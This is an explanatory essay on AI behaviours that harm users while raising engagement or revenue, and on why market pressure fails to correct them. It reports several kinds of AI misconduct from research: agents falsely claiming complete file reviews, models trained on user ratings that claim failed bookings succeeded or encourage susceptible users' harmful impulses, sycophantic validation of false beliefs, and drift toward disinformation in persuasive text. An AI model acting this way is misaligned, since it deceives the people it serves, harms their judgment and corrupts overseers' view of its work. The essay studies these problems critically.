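# AI Behaviors That Fail Users but Raise Engagement or Revenue

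## When a faulty behavior should cost a company money, and when it does not

Companies that sell AI systems have a commercial reason to make them work well. If a chatbot keeps crashing in the middle of an answer, paying customers get annoyed and some cancel. This pressure is called market discipline. It leads a company to fix a fault because the customers who suffer from it stop paying, even without a regulator or any goodwill.

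Some faulty behaviors do not cost a company money. A chatbot may praise a weak business plan, and the pleased user returns the next day. A companion chatbot, sold as a friend, partner or character for a continuing relationship, may deepen a bond that does the user no good. An AI agent, which uses tools such as a file reader to carry out tasks in many steps, may report that it reviewed every document in a folder when it opened only half of them. These are examples of misalignment-like behavior, in which an AI system improves a measured signal, such as approval or usage, against the user's interest. The term implies nothing about intent. A chatbot can flatter people just because its developer trained it on preference signals, which are records of what users liked, such as a thumbs-up.

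### Four links between a fault and a loss

For a fault to cost the developer money, four things have to happen.

1. The user notices the fault.
2. The user attributes it to the product.
3. The user is able and willing to leave.
4. The loss reaches the developer.

Call these links noticing, attribution, exit and loss. One break anywhere is enough for the fault to survive, and a car repair shows how.

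Suppose a garage bills a driver for new brake pads but leaves the old ones in. She cannot see the pads and the car feels the same, so she pays and comes back next year. In this case, noticing has failed. If the brakes begin to squeal after a month, she may blame the wet weather, since brakes squeal for many reasons, and then attribution has failed. If she works out what happened but stays anyway, exit has failed. She may stay because the next garage is forty miles away, or because she is fond of the mechanic, who always tells her how well she looks after the car, and the garage keeps her business either way. Finally, she may take the car elsewhere while the garage loses nothing, because a leasing company owns the car and pays the garage a fixed sum each year.

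Customers sometimes leave the honest seller, which can reward faulty behavior. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013) examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 facilities. Facilities with more competitors passed vehicles at higher rates and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. Drivers wanted to pass, even though the law required an accurate test. This association does not prove that competition caused the leniency, but it is a reason not to assume that a competitive market will correct every bad behavior, especially one that customers want.

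### Search, experience and credence goods

Economists have a standard distinction based on how easily a buyer can judge a product, which Nelson drew in 1970 and restated in *Advertising as Information* (1974). A buyer can judge search qualities, such as the style of a dress, by inspection before paying, but experience qualities, such as the taste of a brand of canned tuna, become clear only after purchase. Nelson argued that the buyer's main control over experience qualities is whether to buy the same brand again. This is the exit link, and it works only if the buyer has learned something from the first purchase.

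*Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the category of credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using them. Repairs and medical treatment are the usual examples.

A chatbot subscription has search, experience and credence qualities. Its price and whether it has a voice mode are search qualities, since anyone can check them before signing up. Its speed and whether its tone grates are experience qualities. Market pressure on these should be strong, because a monthly subscriber decides twelve times a year whether to renew. Whether an agent really read all the contracts it was asked to review is a credence quality, which users can't easily check even afterward. A developer can therefore face strong pressure to fix slow answers but hardly any to fix false reports.

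A quality can fall into different categories for different buyers, because its category depends on how much time, money or skill a user needs to check whether an answer or a report is true. A programmer may be able to read an agent's log of its actions, while her manager sees only the summary. Medicine offers some evidence that sellers treat informed buyers differently. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than a physician or a physician's family member to receive one of seven major surgical interventions.

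Dulleck and Kerschbamer distinguish several ways in which a credence good can go wrong. Undertreatment is providing a simple job when the customer needs a thorough one. Overtreatment is providing an elaborate job when a simple one would do. Overcharging is billing for an expensive service but providing a cheap one, as with the brake pads. An agent's claim to have done a full review after a partial one resembles overcharging, and it is also undertreatment if the unread part contained something important.

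In their model, the market itself keeps experts honest under three fairly specific conditions. First, customers are alike. Second, getting diagnosis and treatment from the same seller is enough cheaper that a customer who has paid for the diagnosis stays for the treatment. Third, the customer can verify which service the seller performed, or a liability rule protects the customer from a cheap service that is inadequate, or both. Asking a mechanic to put the replaced part in the trunk is a familiar way to verify the work. It repairs the noticing link and so changes the seller's incentive.

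The analogy with AI is limited because the model describes sellers who know what the customer needs and may choose to cheat, while an AI developer may not know that its agent skipped a file in a particular customer's folder. But the developer's commercial incentive to find out is weak, like the dishonest mechanic's incentive to reform, because the customer cannot tell.

### Flattery, attachment and overclaiming

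Flattery is the everyday word for much of what researchers call sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear, by agreeing, praising or validating, when the facts or their interests call for something else. It makes users less likely to notice the fault and less likely to leave if they do. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on advice about personal conflicts, in which participants often described the sycophantic model as "objective" or "fair" when it was echoing their own view. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) points out that flattery between people often has an audience, whereas a chatbot flatters one user in private, so there is usually no bystander to correct the user. The paper also cites studies in which people responded warmly to a computer's praise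 although they recognized that it was insincere, which suggests that even users who notice the flattery may not want to leave.

Attachment is a user's emotional bond with a chatbot, which makes the chatbot's absence or alteration feel like a loss. It breaks the link between a faulty behavior and users leaving, because leaving hurts. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which about 2,000 British adults were assigned to talk for four weeks with versions of one AI model. The versions were adjusted to be more or less relationship-seeking, meaning warm, personal and inclined to show interest in a continuing bond. People who talked with the relationship-seeking versions reported about six points more sadness when conversations ended than people who talked with the relationship-avoiding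 ones. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to psychosocial health. This is weaker than a finding of harm, so it is debatable whether attachment itself is a fault, but the results do show why a user might stay with a product that is doing little for them. The issue also extends beyond companion apps, since a third of the participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general-purpose products such as ChatGPT.

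Overclaiming means reporting an action or level of completion that the agent's own records contradict. It makes the failure harder for users to notice, and the only thing they enjoy is the belief that the job is done. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models feasible file-review tasks that were small enough for each model to read in full. The agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs. They explicitly claimed a complete review in just over half of those incomplete runs and didn't mention the gap in about another quarter. Agents that falsely claimed completeness missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read from every file.

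To catch this, a customer would have to go through the record of the agent's actions or repeat the review, which is the work they used an agent to avoid. If a missed defect causes trouble months later, the customer may also fail to attribute the trouble to the agent, because they would have to connect a broken payment system with one line in an old report.

A customer who learns that an agent never opened the files has a clear reason to complain, and telling customers the truth would do a lot to restore the market pressure on companies to fix such failures. Flattery and attachment are harder to correct this way, because a user can know about them and still want more.

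### What companies can see

A developer with millions of users cannot ask each of them about their experience, so it tracks a few metrics. Engagement is how much people use a product, measured in messages, minutes or sessions. Retention is the share of users who come back after a stated period, and churn is the share who leave. If 100 people sign up in January and 60 are still using the app a month later, one-month retention is 60% and churn is 40%. Both affect lifetime value, the total margin a company expects from a customer before that customer leaves.

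Companies run A/B tests to find out whether a change affects these numbers. They randomly assign users to different versions of a product and compare what the groups do. Random assignment makes this a good way to establish that the change caused the difference, but a higher number doesn't necessarily mean a better product.

The best example comes from an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in which a bug showed users very poor results (Kohavi, 2012). Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue also rose significantly, probably because people who did not find what they wanted searched again, and advertisements looked more attractive beside bad results. Anyone who judged the experiment by those two measures would have kept the bug. Users presumably noticed that something was wrong, but in the short run their dissatisfaction increased both queries and revenue. The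 loss link failed even though nobody had to want a worse search engine for this to happen.

### Liking, usage and revenue

People who write about flattering or clingy AI often conflate the claims that users like the behavior, that they use the product more because of it, and that the company earns more. People report what they like through ratings or choices between answers. Usage is how much they use the product, and revenue is what they or advertisers pay. The Bing bug raised usage and revenue even though hardly anyone can have liked the change, so inferring one of the three from another is unsafe.

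People can also come to like a product less while wanting it more. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants rated the relationship-seeking AI 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding one after the first conversation, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. (This rating measures how much people liked the AI, not how much they used it.) Over the same weeks, sadness at parting grew, mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access. Participants with the relationship-seeking versions also became more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Psychologists call this a separation of "liking" from "wanting". The trial can't show how much wanting increases usage, because it prescribed a short conversation every weekday.

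Usage and revenue can also move in opposite directions. Bing (2013) described a test in which adding links to its advertisements raised revenue but lowered measures of user engagement. The company then showed fewer ads per query, and the feature still brought in tens of millions of dollars a year with a neutral effect on users. For an AI developer, usage can rise while profit falls. On a flat monthly subscription, an extra hour of conversation uses computing power but brings in no extra fee, so heavy use is profitable only if it keeps the customer subscribed or draws in new ones.

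The evidence is strongest that users like faulty behaviors, especially flattery. In experiments with 2,405 participants in total, Cheng and colleagues found that people rated sycophantic answers roughly 9 to 15% higher in quality and trusted the model more. Participants also said they were more likely to return with similar questions, by about 13% in the main comparisons. The paper concludes that sycophancy "drives engagement" and that market forces alone are unlikely to fix it. The second conclusion seems safer to me.

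[Correction: the last sentence above is garbled. It should read: "Of the two conclusions, the one about market forces is the safer."]

The experiments recorded what people said they would do after one encounter, but not their later usage or payments. A fault can persist simply because users are content to come back, but a company has a positive reason to keep or increase it only if it brings in money. Showing that it does requires data on what users went on to do and what they paid under versions of a product that differed only in that behavior. Developers can collect this data with their own A/B tests. Outsiders mostly have to work from ratings, stated intentions and whatever companies publish.

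## How user approval and usage data shape a model's behavior

Developers can train a chatbot on the same records they use to compare two versions of it. This training makes whatever pleases users or keeps them typing more common in the product. That includes clear explanations and good jokes, and it can include flattery.

### From a reaction to a new version

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he is about to quit his job and open a bakery, and expects to break even in three months. The chatbot produces two answers, and the app asks which he prefers. He picks the one that calls the plan exciting and starts on a shopping list over the one that warns him three months is very optimistic.

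When a user chooses between two replies, the developer can store the choice as a preference signal, as OpenAI has done with ChatGPT users. Other signals include asking for a different reply or simply continuing the conversation. Developers can also pay annotators to compare answers, but users' reactions are free. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives this as one reason for the growing interest in training on users' reactions.

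Once engineers have collected enough of people's choices between answers, they train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer. It takes a question and an answer and returns a score. The engineers adjust it until the answers people chose score higher than the ones they rejected. The reward model has no information about what happened after someone followed an answer, so its score can't account for whether the advice worked.

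The engineers can then use the scores to train the chatbot, so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Or they can leave the chatbot unchanged, have it draft several answers to each message, and send the user the one with the highest score.

Finally, the company runs an A/B test. If people who got the new version come back more often, the company ships it and uses their reactions in the next round of training.

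The man with the bakery picked the answer he liked, the engineers fitted a model to their data, and a manager shipped the version with better retention. None of them was trying to flatter anyone. For many questions, this process is a decent way to improve a chatbot, since people also like answers that are clear and correct. It fails when the answer people like is not the one that serves them. The man would discover the problem with his answer months after the developer had logged his choice.

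### How training enlarges a small preference

Engineers commonly turn choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here P(A over B) is the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B, r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and exp(z) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power z. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores. If the gap is zero, people are equally likely to choose either answer. The gap equals the natural logarithm of the odds that a person prefers A to B, so if people choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time, its score is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405.

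Chasing that score without limit would be risky, because the reward model is only an approximation of what people want. Developers therefore add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. They measure the distance with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same answers. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze this procedure, which is a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If the training works perfectly, it ends at:

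π\*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / λ) / Z(x)

In this formula, x is the user's message and y is a possible answer. π₀(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gives that answer, and π\*(y | x) is the probability after training. The score is r(x, y), and λ is the weight of the penalty, so a smaller λ means a harder push toward high scores. Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. (Shapira and colleagues write the formula with β, which is 1/λ.)

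For the bakery question, dividing the formula for the agreeing answer by the formula for the correcting one cancels Z(x), so the new odds of agreeing are the old odds multiplied by exp(gap/λ). With a gap of 0.405 and a penalty weight λ of 0.1, the multiplier is exp(4.05), or about 58. A model that agreed half the time, at odds of 1 to 1, now has odds of 58 to 1 and agrees about 98% of the time.

Here, training greatly amplifies a mild preference. Four in ten people wanted the warning, but the trained chatbot gives it about one time in sixty. This result depends heavily on the penalty weight, and the value of 0.1 is only illustrative.

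With a weight of 1, the same chatbot would agree 60% of the time, matching people's choices. The result also depends on how often the model agreed before training. A model that agreed only once in a thousand times would still agree only about 5% of the time after the harder push. Shapira and colleagues note more generally that training shifts a model very little where it was already confident. This suggests that training could increase flattery more on a question like the bakery one, where a model could go either way, than on the capital of France.

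A majority preference for agreement does not always produce this effect. Suppose the chatbot has ten equally likely ways to agree with the man and one way to correct him. People prefer each of nine agreeing answers to the correction by 60 to 40, but the tenth is so gushing that 99 people in 100 prefer the correction. The average score for agreeing is then slightly below the score for correcting, because the one large loss outweighs the nine small wins. Very light training would make the chatbot agree slightly less often. At a penalty weight of 0.1, however, the gushing answer almost disappears, the nine milder ones become much more common, and the odds of agreeing rise about 52-fold. Stronger training can therefore remove flattery that puts people off while increasing the flattery they like.

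Filtering has a similar effect. If a chatbot agrees with the user half the time and agreeing answers always score higher, picking the highest-scoring of four drafts yields agreement 15 times out of 16, since all four drafts disagree with the user only 1 time in 16.

### Do people's choices favor agreement?

This arithmetic applies only if the data already leans toward agreement. According to Shapira and colleagues, Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities.

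Shapira and colleagues then tested whether reward models learn the bias toward agreement. They took factual questions and added a user's wrong guess, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the endorsing replies scored higher on average. When the researchers generated several drafts for each of those questions and kept the highest-scoring one, the chatbot's replies became more sycophantic as the number of drafts grew.

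On the remaining questions, the same procedure made the model less sycophantic. So optimizing for approval does not always increase flattery, and on factual questions it more often reduces it. Even so, a model was more sycophantic overall after full RLHF training than before it. These questions had known answers, though, and the result may not carry over to personal advice or to companies' private reward models.

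Shapira and colleagues also suspect that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the question judges the answers, because that person may believe the mistake in it. They did not test this. If they are right, replacing paid annotators with users would make the chatbot more sycophantic, though the data would cost less.

### Chai's experiments with usage data

A company can also train a model on what users do instead of what they say they prefer. Chai Research, which runs a companion chatbot app, published an early account of this in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023). The researchers started with GPT-J, an open model that is small by today's standards, and trained it further on novels and other literature because ordinary conversation data had made it bland.

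The researchers then labeled the chatbot's replies automatically, based on what users did next. A reply counted as engaging if the user kept writing, or if the user did not press the button for a different reply. The researchers called these pseudo-labels because no annotator had judged the replies. They trained a reward model to predict the labels. The chatbot then drafted four replies to each message, and the app sent the one that the reward model scored highest.

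The company ran A/B tests on groups of 10,000 new users, comparing this system with the same chatbot without the filter. According to the paper's abstract, conversations became up to 70% longer and retention rose by more than 30%. The retention increase is relative, so if 100 of every 1,000 new users would have been active on day 30 without the filter, about 130 would have been active with it. The conversation length figure needs more caution, because the highest number in the detailed results is about 54% and the averages leave out conversations of more than 100 messages. The paper is also a company preprint that still has placeholders where some numbers should be.

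The most useful result is a 30-day comparison of reward models that predicted different things.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Training for longer conversations produced the longest conversations, but training to avoid unsatisfactory replies brought back about twice as many extra users. The margins of error on the retention figures are around 4.5 points, so the difference is probably real. A developer who looked only at conversation length would have picked the version with the weakest retention of the three.

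Explicit praise was also a poor guide. Users gave the top rating, four stars, to 84% of the replies they rated. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, within the margin of error. One that predicted three stars or more, and so separated the replies people disliked from the rest, lengthened them by almost 10%.

Each tenfold increase in training data added about 11 percentage points to the filter's gain in conversation length, compared with 5 points for a tenfold increase in the size of the reward model. A popular app therefore has an advantage in becoming more engaging, because its users supply the data.

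Irvine and colleagues did not report what the winning replies had in common, so their experiment does not show that the chatbot treated people worse. The replies may have been warmer or clingier, but they may also have been funnier or less confused, since GPT-J's replies had much room for improvement in both respects. The experiment does show that a company can substantially raise retention using only behavior logs, without learning why the new replies work.

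Chai went on to use the same kind of measure to choose between whole chatbots. In *Blending Is All You Need*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared three small models, OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5, and a "blend" that chose one of the small models at random for each reply. In a 30-day test, the blend beat GPT-3.5 on both engagement and retention, at a fraction of the running cost. Lu and colleagues present this as higher-quality conversation, but their evidence is that people returned more and stayed longer. They warn that retention may not capture what really matters, and they also measure time spent per visiting user.

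### Long conversations and return visits

Data from an older chatbot give another reason not to treat a long conversation as a sign that the user will return. Microsoft ran Zo, a chatbot with the persona of a 21-year-old woman, on several messaging platforms from 2016 to 2019. In *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor*, Brinkman and Grudin (2024) studied the complete chat logs of 2,000 people who used Zo in its first year. The 10% of users with the longest average sessions had fewer sessions than average, and the 10% with the most sessions had shorter sessions than average.

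Zo kept almost no memory between sessions, so people who had confided in it could return the next day to find that it remembered nothing. That may have discouraged them from coming back, and a modern chatbot with memory might keep them. Part of the pattern could also come from how averages work, since someone who visited once and talked for three hours has a very high average session length, while someone with fifty visits is unlikely to keep that up. The logs show only a correlation, so a designer can't tell from them whether cutting conversations short would bring people back.

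Some groups of Zo users scored high on both exchanges per session and number of sessions. People who treated Zo as a girlfriend averaged about 40 exchanges per session and 10 sessions, and people who treated it as a friend averaged 23 and 12. Those who mainly wanted conversation averaged 18 and 4. On either measure, the users who looked most valuable to a developer would include people who had formed a bond with the software.

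Anger can also look like interest in usage data. Brinkman and Grudin found that some people who did little except curse at Zo, often in capital letters, had above-average engagement. Under Chai's simplest label, every insult that drew another insult would have counted as an engaging reply.

### When only a few users reward bad behavior

An average can hide what happens to a small group of users. Williams and colleagues tested this by training chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked with the simulated users, and the researchers then trained it on their ratings. The conversations covered therapy-like talk, travel and other bookings, advice about risky choices, and politics.

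Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. In the booking conversations, the booking tool returned an error that users could not see, and users tended to give the model bad ratings when it admitted the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip. This is a clear case of users failing to notice harm, because they rated the conversation before they could discover that they had no ticket.

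In the therapy-like conversations, the researchers varied the share of users who would reward harmful encouragement. They gave these users backgrounds suggesting they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and described the rest as independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful impulses while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result held when the backgrounds did not mention gullibility. A model is less able to target paid annotators this way, because it usually has no information about the person who will rate it, whereas users reveal a lot about themselves in conversation.

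When 2% of users were susceptible, standard public tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not catch the change, as the trained model scored the same as the original. An ordinary A/B test would also miss it, because 98% of users would notice nothing wrong and the other 2% would give higher ratings. The researchers also used another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the trained model from falsely saying that bookings were complete, but it learned to steer people away from booking instead.

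The important limitation is that Williams and colleagues decided in advance that some users would reward harmful answers. They showed how training on feedback from such users changes a model, but not how many such users exist or how consistently real people would behave that way. They also call their set-up for advice about risky choices unrealistic, because simulated users who took the harmful step went on to have a good experience. The 2% result is better read as a reason to be wary of averages than as a forecast.

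### Competing for customers, voters and clicks

Businesses that use a model can apply similar pressure by training it to win over their audience. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, simulated this with two small open models, Qwen and Llama. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. The researchers trained the model on the version the majority preferred. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the reasons the audience gave for its choices. A separate model, GPT-4o, checked the results for misrepresentation, disinformation and other problems.

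In one of the paper's headline results, a 7.5% gain in engagement on social media came with 188.6% more disinformation. But some of the headline results pair figures from different models or training methods. The table below therefore covers only text feedback and compares each model with its own untrained version. A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement.

| Task and model | Win rate against untrained version | Share of messages flagged, before and after |
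|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation: 2.28% to 2.60% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation: 5.08% to 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation: 1.66% to 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation: 7.78% to 5.53% |

Disinformation from Qwen nearly tripled, which is a real concern, although more than 95% of its posts still passed the check. The rise in misrepresentation from Llama is hard to distinguish from noise, since repeated checks of the untrained model gave rates from 1.76% to 2.54%. Gaining popularity also does not always require misleading people, since Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate.

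El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by traits such as age and income instead of written biographies. Populist rhetoric and sales misrepresentation rose again on average, but election disinformation did not change and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly. Support for the broad claim that competition makes models less honest is therefore mixed, and depends on who is judging and what counts as dishonest.

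Real people shared some of the simulated audience's taste. In a test of the sales pitches, they preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), but they chose between pitches without buying or using the products. In one pitch, the trained model said a watch case was made of soft silicone, which the product description did not mention. A customer who bought the case could feel the material and return the case, and El and Zou acknowledge that real users may punish invented claims in ways their simulated audience could not.

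## What happens when an AI tells users they are right

When a chatbot tells a user she was right to skip her sister's wedding, she has no direct way to check that opinion. Several research groups have measured how often chatbots give such answers and how the answers affect users. Their experiments are good evidence about the effects on people's judgment, but weaker evidence about the effects on what companies earn.

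### How often chatbots take the user's side

Tests that use questions with known answers miss much of this behavior. For example, if a user writes that she thinks she did something wrong, and the chatbot replies that she did what was right for her, it contradicts what she said but still flatters her. Cheng and colleagues call this social sycophancy, meaning excessive affirmation of a user's actions, perspective or self-image.

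The researchers tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, on three sets of messages. For each set, they calculated an action endorsement rate. Of the replies that took a clear position, this is the share that approved of what the user had done or planned to do.

The main finding is that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", which could mean a relative increase or a gap in percentage points. On ordinary requests for advice, human respondents endorsed the user's action 39% of the time. A rate 49% higher would be about 58%, while a rate 49 points higher would be 88%.

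The paper doesn't state whether the gap is in percentage points or a ratio, but its figures suggest percentage points. The results for advice requests show each model's difference from the 39% human rate. The averages for the three sets are 48, 51 and 47, with a mean of about 49. The human rate in one set was zero, so a ratio can't be calculated for it.

It is better to look at the three sets separately, because the comparison is different in each.

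| Messages | Models' average endorsement rate | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for advice | About 87% (39% plus 48 points) | 39% |
| 2,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts | 51% | 0% |
| 6,560 statements about harmful actions | 47% | None given |

The figure for the Reddit posts is zero because the researchers chose only posts where the community had ruled that the writer was in the wrong. The models still sided with the writer about half the time. The harmful actions included pretending to have sent documents on time and pasting a former supervisor's signature onto new work.

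### Friendlier models make more mistakes

A developer can increase this behavior unintentionally. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five models, including GPT-4o, to sound warmer. They took about 3,700 chatbot replies from real conversations, had GPT-4o rewrite them in a friendlier style with the same content, and trained the models on the rewritten replies. They then asked the models questions about medicine, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

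The warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often on average than the originals. (The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is above the average for any of the four tests.) The gap was largest with some of the users who may most need an accurate answer: 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief and 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness.

The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. Those models did about as well as the originals or better, so retraining alone probably did not cause the errors. The cause may be that people soften the truth to be kind, and models learn the two habits together from human writing.

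On standard tests of general knowledge and math, the warm models mostly scored about the same as before. A company might want a friendlier chatbot for ordinary reasons, run those tests, and release it without noticing what had gotten worse. But commercial developers may have more careful ways to add warmth. The experiments also measured the models' answers without showing them to users.

### What one conversation does to people's judgment

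Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments to find out how people react, and registered their plans in advance. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from Reddit. The community had ruled against the original writer in each dispute, but participants did not know this. Each participant read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behavior.

In the third experiment, 800 people described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an AI for eight turns. The sycophantic version was set up to endorse users about as often as leading commercial systems do. Afterward, participants rated how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing.

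The table shows how the sycophantic group differed from the other group on seven-point scales.

| Experiment | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the reply's tone | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, varying the stated source | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest in the live chat, the setting closest to ordinary use, perhaps because people have firmer views about their own quarrels than about a stranger's. Even there, participants' belief that they were right rose by about 25% and their willingness to repair the relationship fell by about 10%. In letters to the other person in the dispute, about 75% of the nonsycophantic group apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of the sycophantic group.

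Replies in a warm, humanlike tone were no more persuasive than neutral ones. People trusted a reply less when told it came from an AI, but it swayed them just as much. Labeling replies "AI-generated" would therefore do little to protect users from bad validation.

These experiments compared an AI that approved with one that disapproved. The researchers left out a neutral version because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. This is a weakness because some of the gap may come from criticism making people more apologetic, rather than flattery making them less so.

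*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to suspect this. The study compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one in a test with 1,099 people. After a single conversation about a conflict, the sycophantic AI had not made people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Cheng and colleagues used different measures, so both results can be right.

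The commercial argument has the same weakness. The 13% rise in participants' stated likelihood of returning is relative to an AI that told them they were wrong. A company that wanted to reduce flattery could have its AI disagree more gently, and might lose fewer returning users.

### Why sensible people fall for it

Cheng and colleagues found that flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. A reader who is already annoyed with that person may not notice the omission. Flattering replies also had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as more objective.

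*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows how a chatbot could mislead a perfectly logical person without appealing to their vanity. Someone with a hunch asks the chatbot for more evidence. The chatbot picks examples that fit the hunch, and the person mistakes them for a fair sample of the world.

Suppose a woman has to guess a rule about sequences of three numbers, all drawn from the even numbers from 2 to 20. She can't decide between "any three even numbers", which is correct and allows 1,000 sequences, and "even numbers that go up by two", which allows only 8.

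She now sees 8-10-12. If the source picks at random from the sequences the correct rule allows, this sequence has a 1 in 1,000 chance under the correct rule and a 1 in 8 chance under the narrower rule she guessed, so she should multiply her odds in favor of her guess by 125. But if the chatbot picked 8-10-12 to match her guess, she would have seen something like it whichever rule was correct, so it gives her no evidence for either. A sequence such as 14-2-8 would have ruled out her guess.

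Batista and Griffiths prove a more general result:

average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀)

Here h is any hypothesis, d₀ is what people knew before the conversation, and d₁ is the example the chatbot supplied. The formula holds if people state guesses in proportion to how strongly they believe them, and the chatbot draws examples that fit the guess it receives. The average belief in each hypothesis across many users then stays the same, because the examples reflect only what users already believed. If 10 people in 100 would have proposed the true rule before the conversation, about 10 in 100 still would afterward. But each person who keeps testing the same guess grows more certain of it.

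An experiment with 557 people and GPT-5.1 tested this idea. Everyone started with the sequence 2-4-6 and tried to guess the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Between rounds, the chatbot gave them a new sequence.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
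|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

People whose chatbot had no special instructions did no better than people whose chatbot was instructed to confirm their guesses. The first group also became slightly more confident, though about 94% of them were wrong.

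Another group used a chatbot instructed to praise them enthusiastically, and 11.8% of that group found the rule. Each group had only about 100 people, so the difference from the unmodified chatbot could be chance. Still, there is no sign that praise was what kept people from finding the rule. The selection of examples seems to matter more, and a user who has learned to discount compliments could easily miss it.

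The unmodified chatbot may not have been sycophantic. Batista and Griffiths suggest that it may have taken a stated guess as a request to check that guess, and so offered examples that fit. The puzzle was also abstract, with little at stake. But the participants wanted to find the rule, and the chatbot's default behavior made this harder than random numbers did.

### Validation in real conversations

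Something similar happens outside the laboratory, though seldom in its most serious form. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The team included researchers at Anthropic, Claude's developer. To protect users' privacy, the team used AI models to classify the conversations, looking for ones that could lead people to false beliefs, or to judgments or actions that did not reflect their own values.

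A severe risk of false beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The most common cause was sycophantic validation, and outright invention was rare. In some conversations, Claude agreed with users that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were stalking them, treating technical glitches and coincidences as proof. Users typically asked for confirmation, got it and built on it, so their beliefs grew more elaborate.

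Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software development. One reason may be that programmers can run the code and see whether it works.

The researchers also found signs that some users had adopted false beliefs, and in many cases had acted on them by ending relationships or sending confrontational messages. Most of these users continued to hold the beliefs. People who had sent a partner or relative a message Claude wrote were more likely to express regret, sometimes immediately. They can get an angry reply within minutes, whereas someone who believes they are under secret surveillance can interpret almost any event as further proof.

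People who still hold the false belief have no reason to complain and may even be pleased, which weakens market discipline. In a separate collection of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe risk had higher thumbs-up rates than average. If a developer trains on such ratings, it rewards the riskier replies.

The ratings are valuable because they come from people using a real product, but they cover only those who chose to give feedback. They also do not prove that validation caused the approval. As the researchers acknowledge, some people may simply want to hand difficult decisions to someone else. A classifier estimated the risk in each case from a single conversation, so many of these users may not have been harmed.

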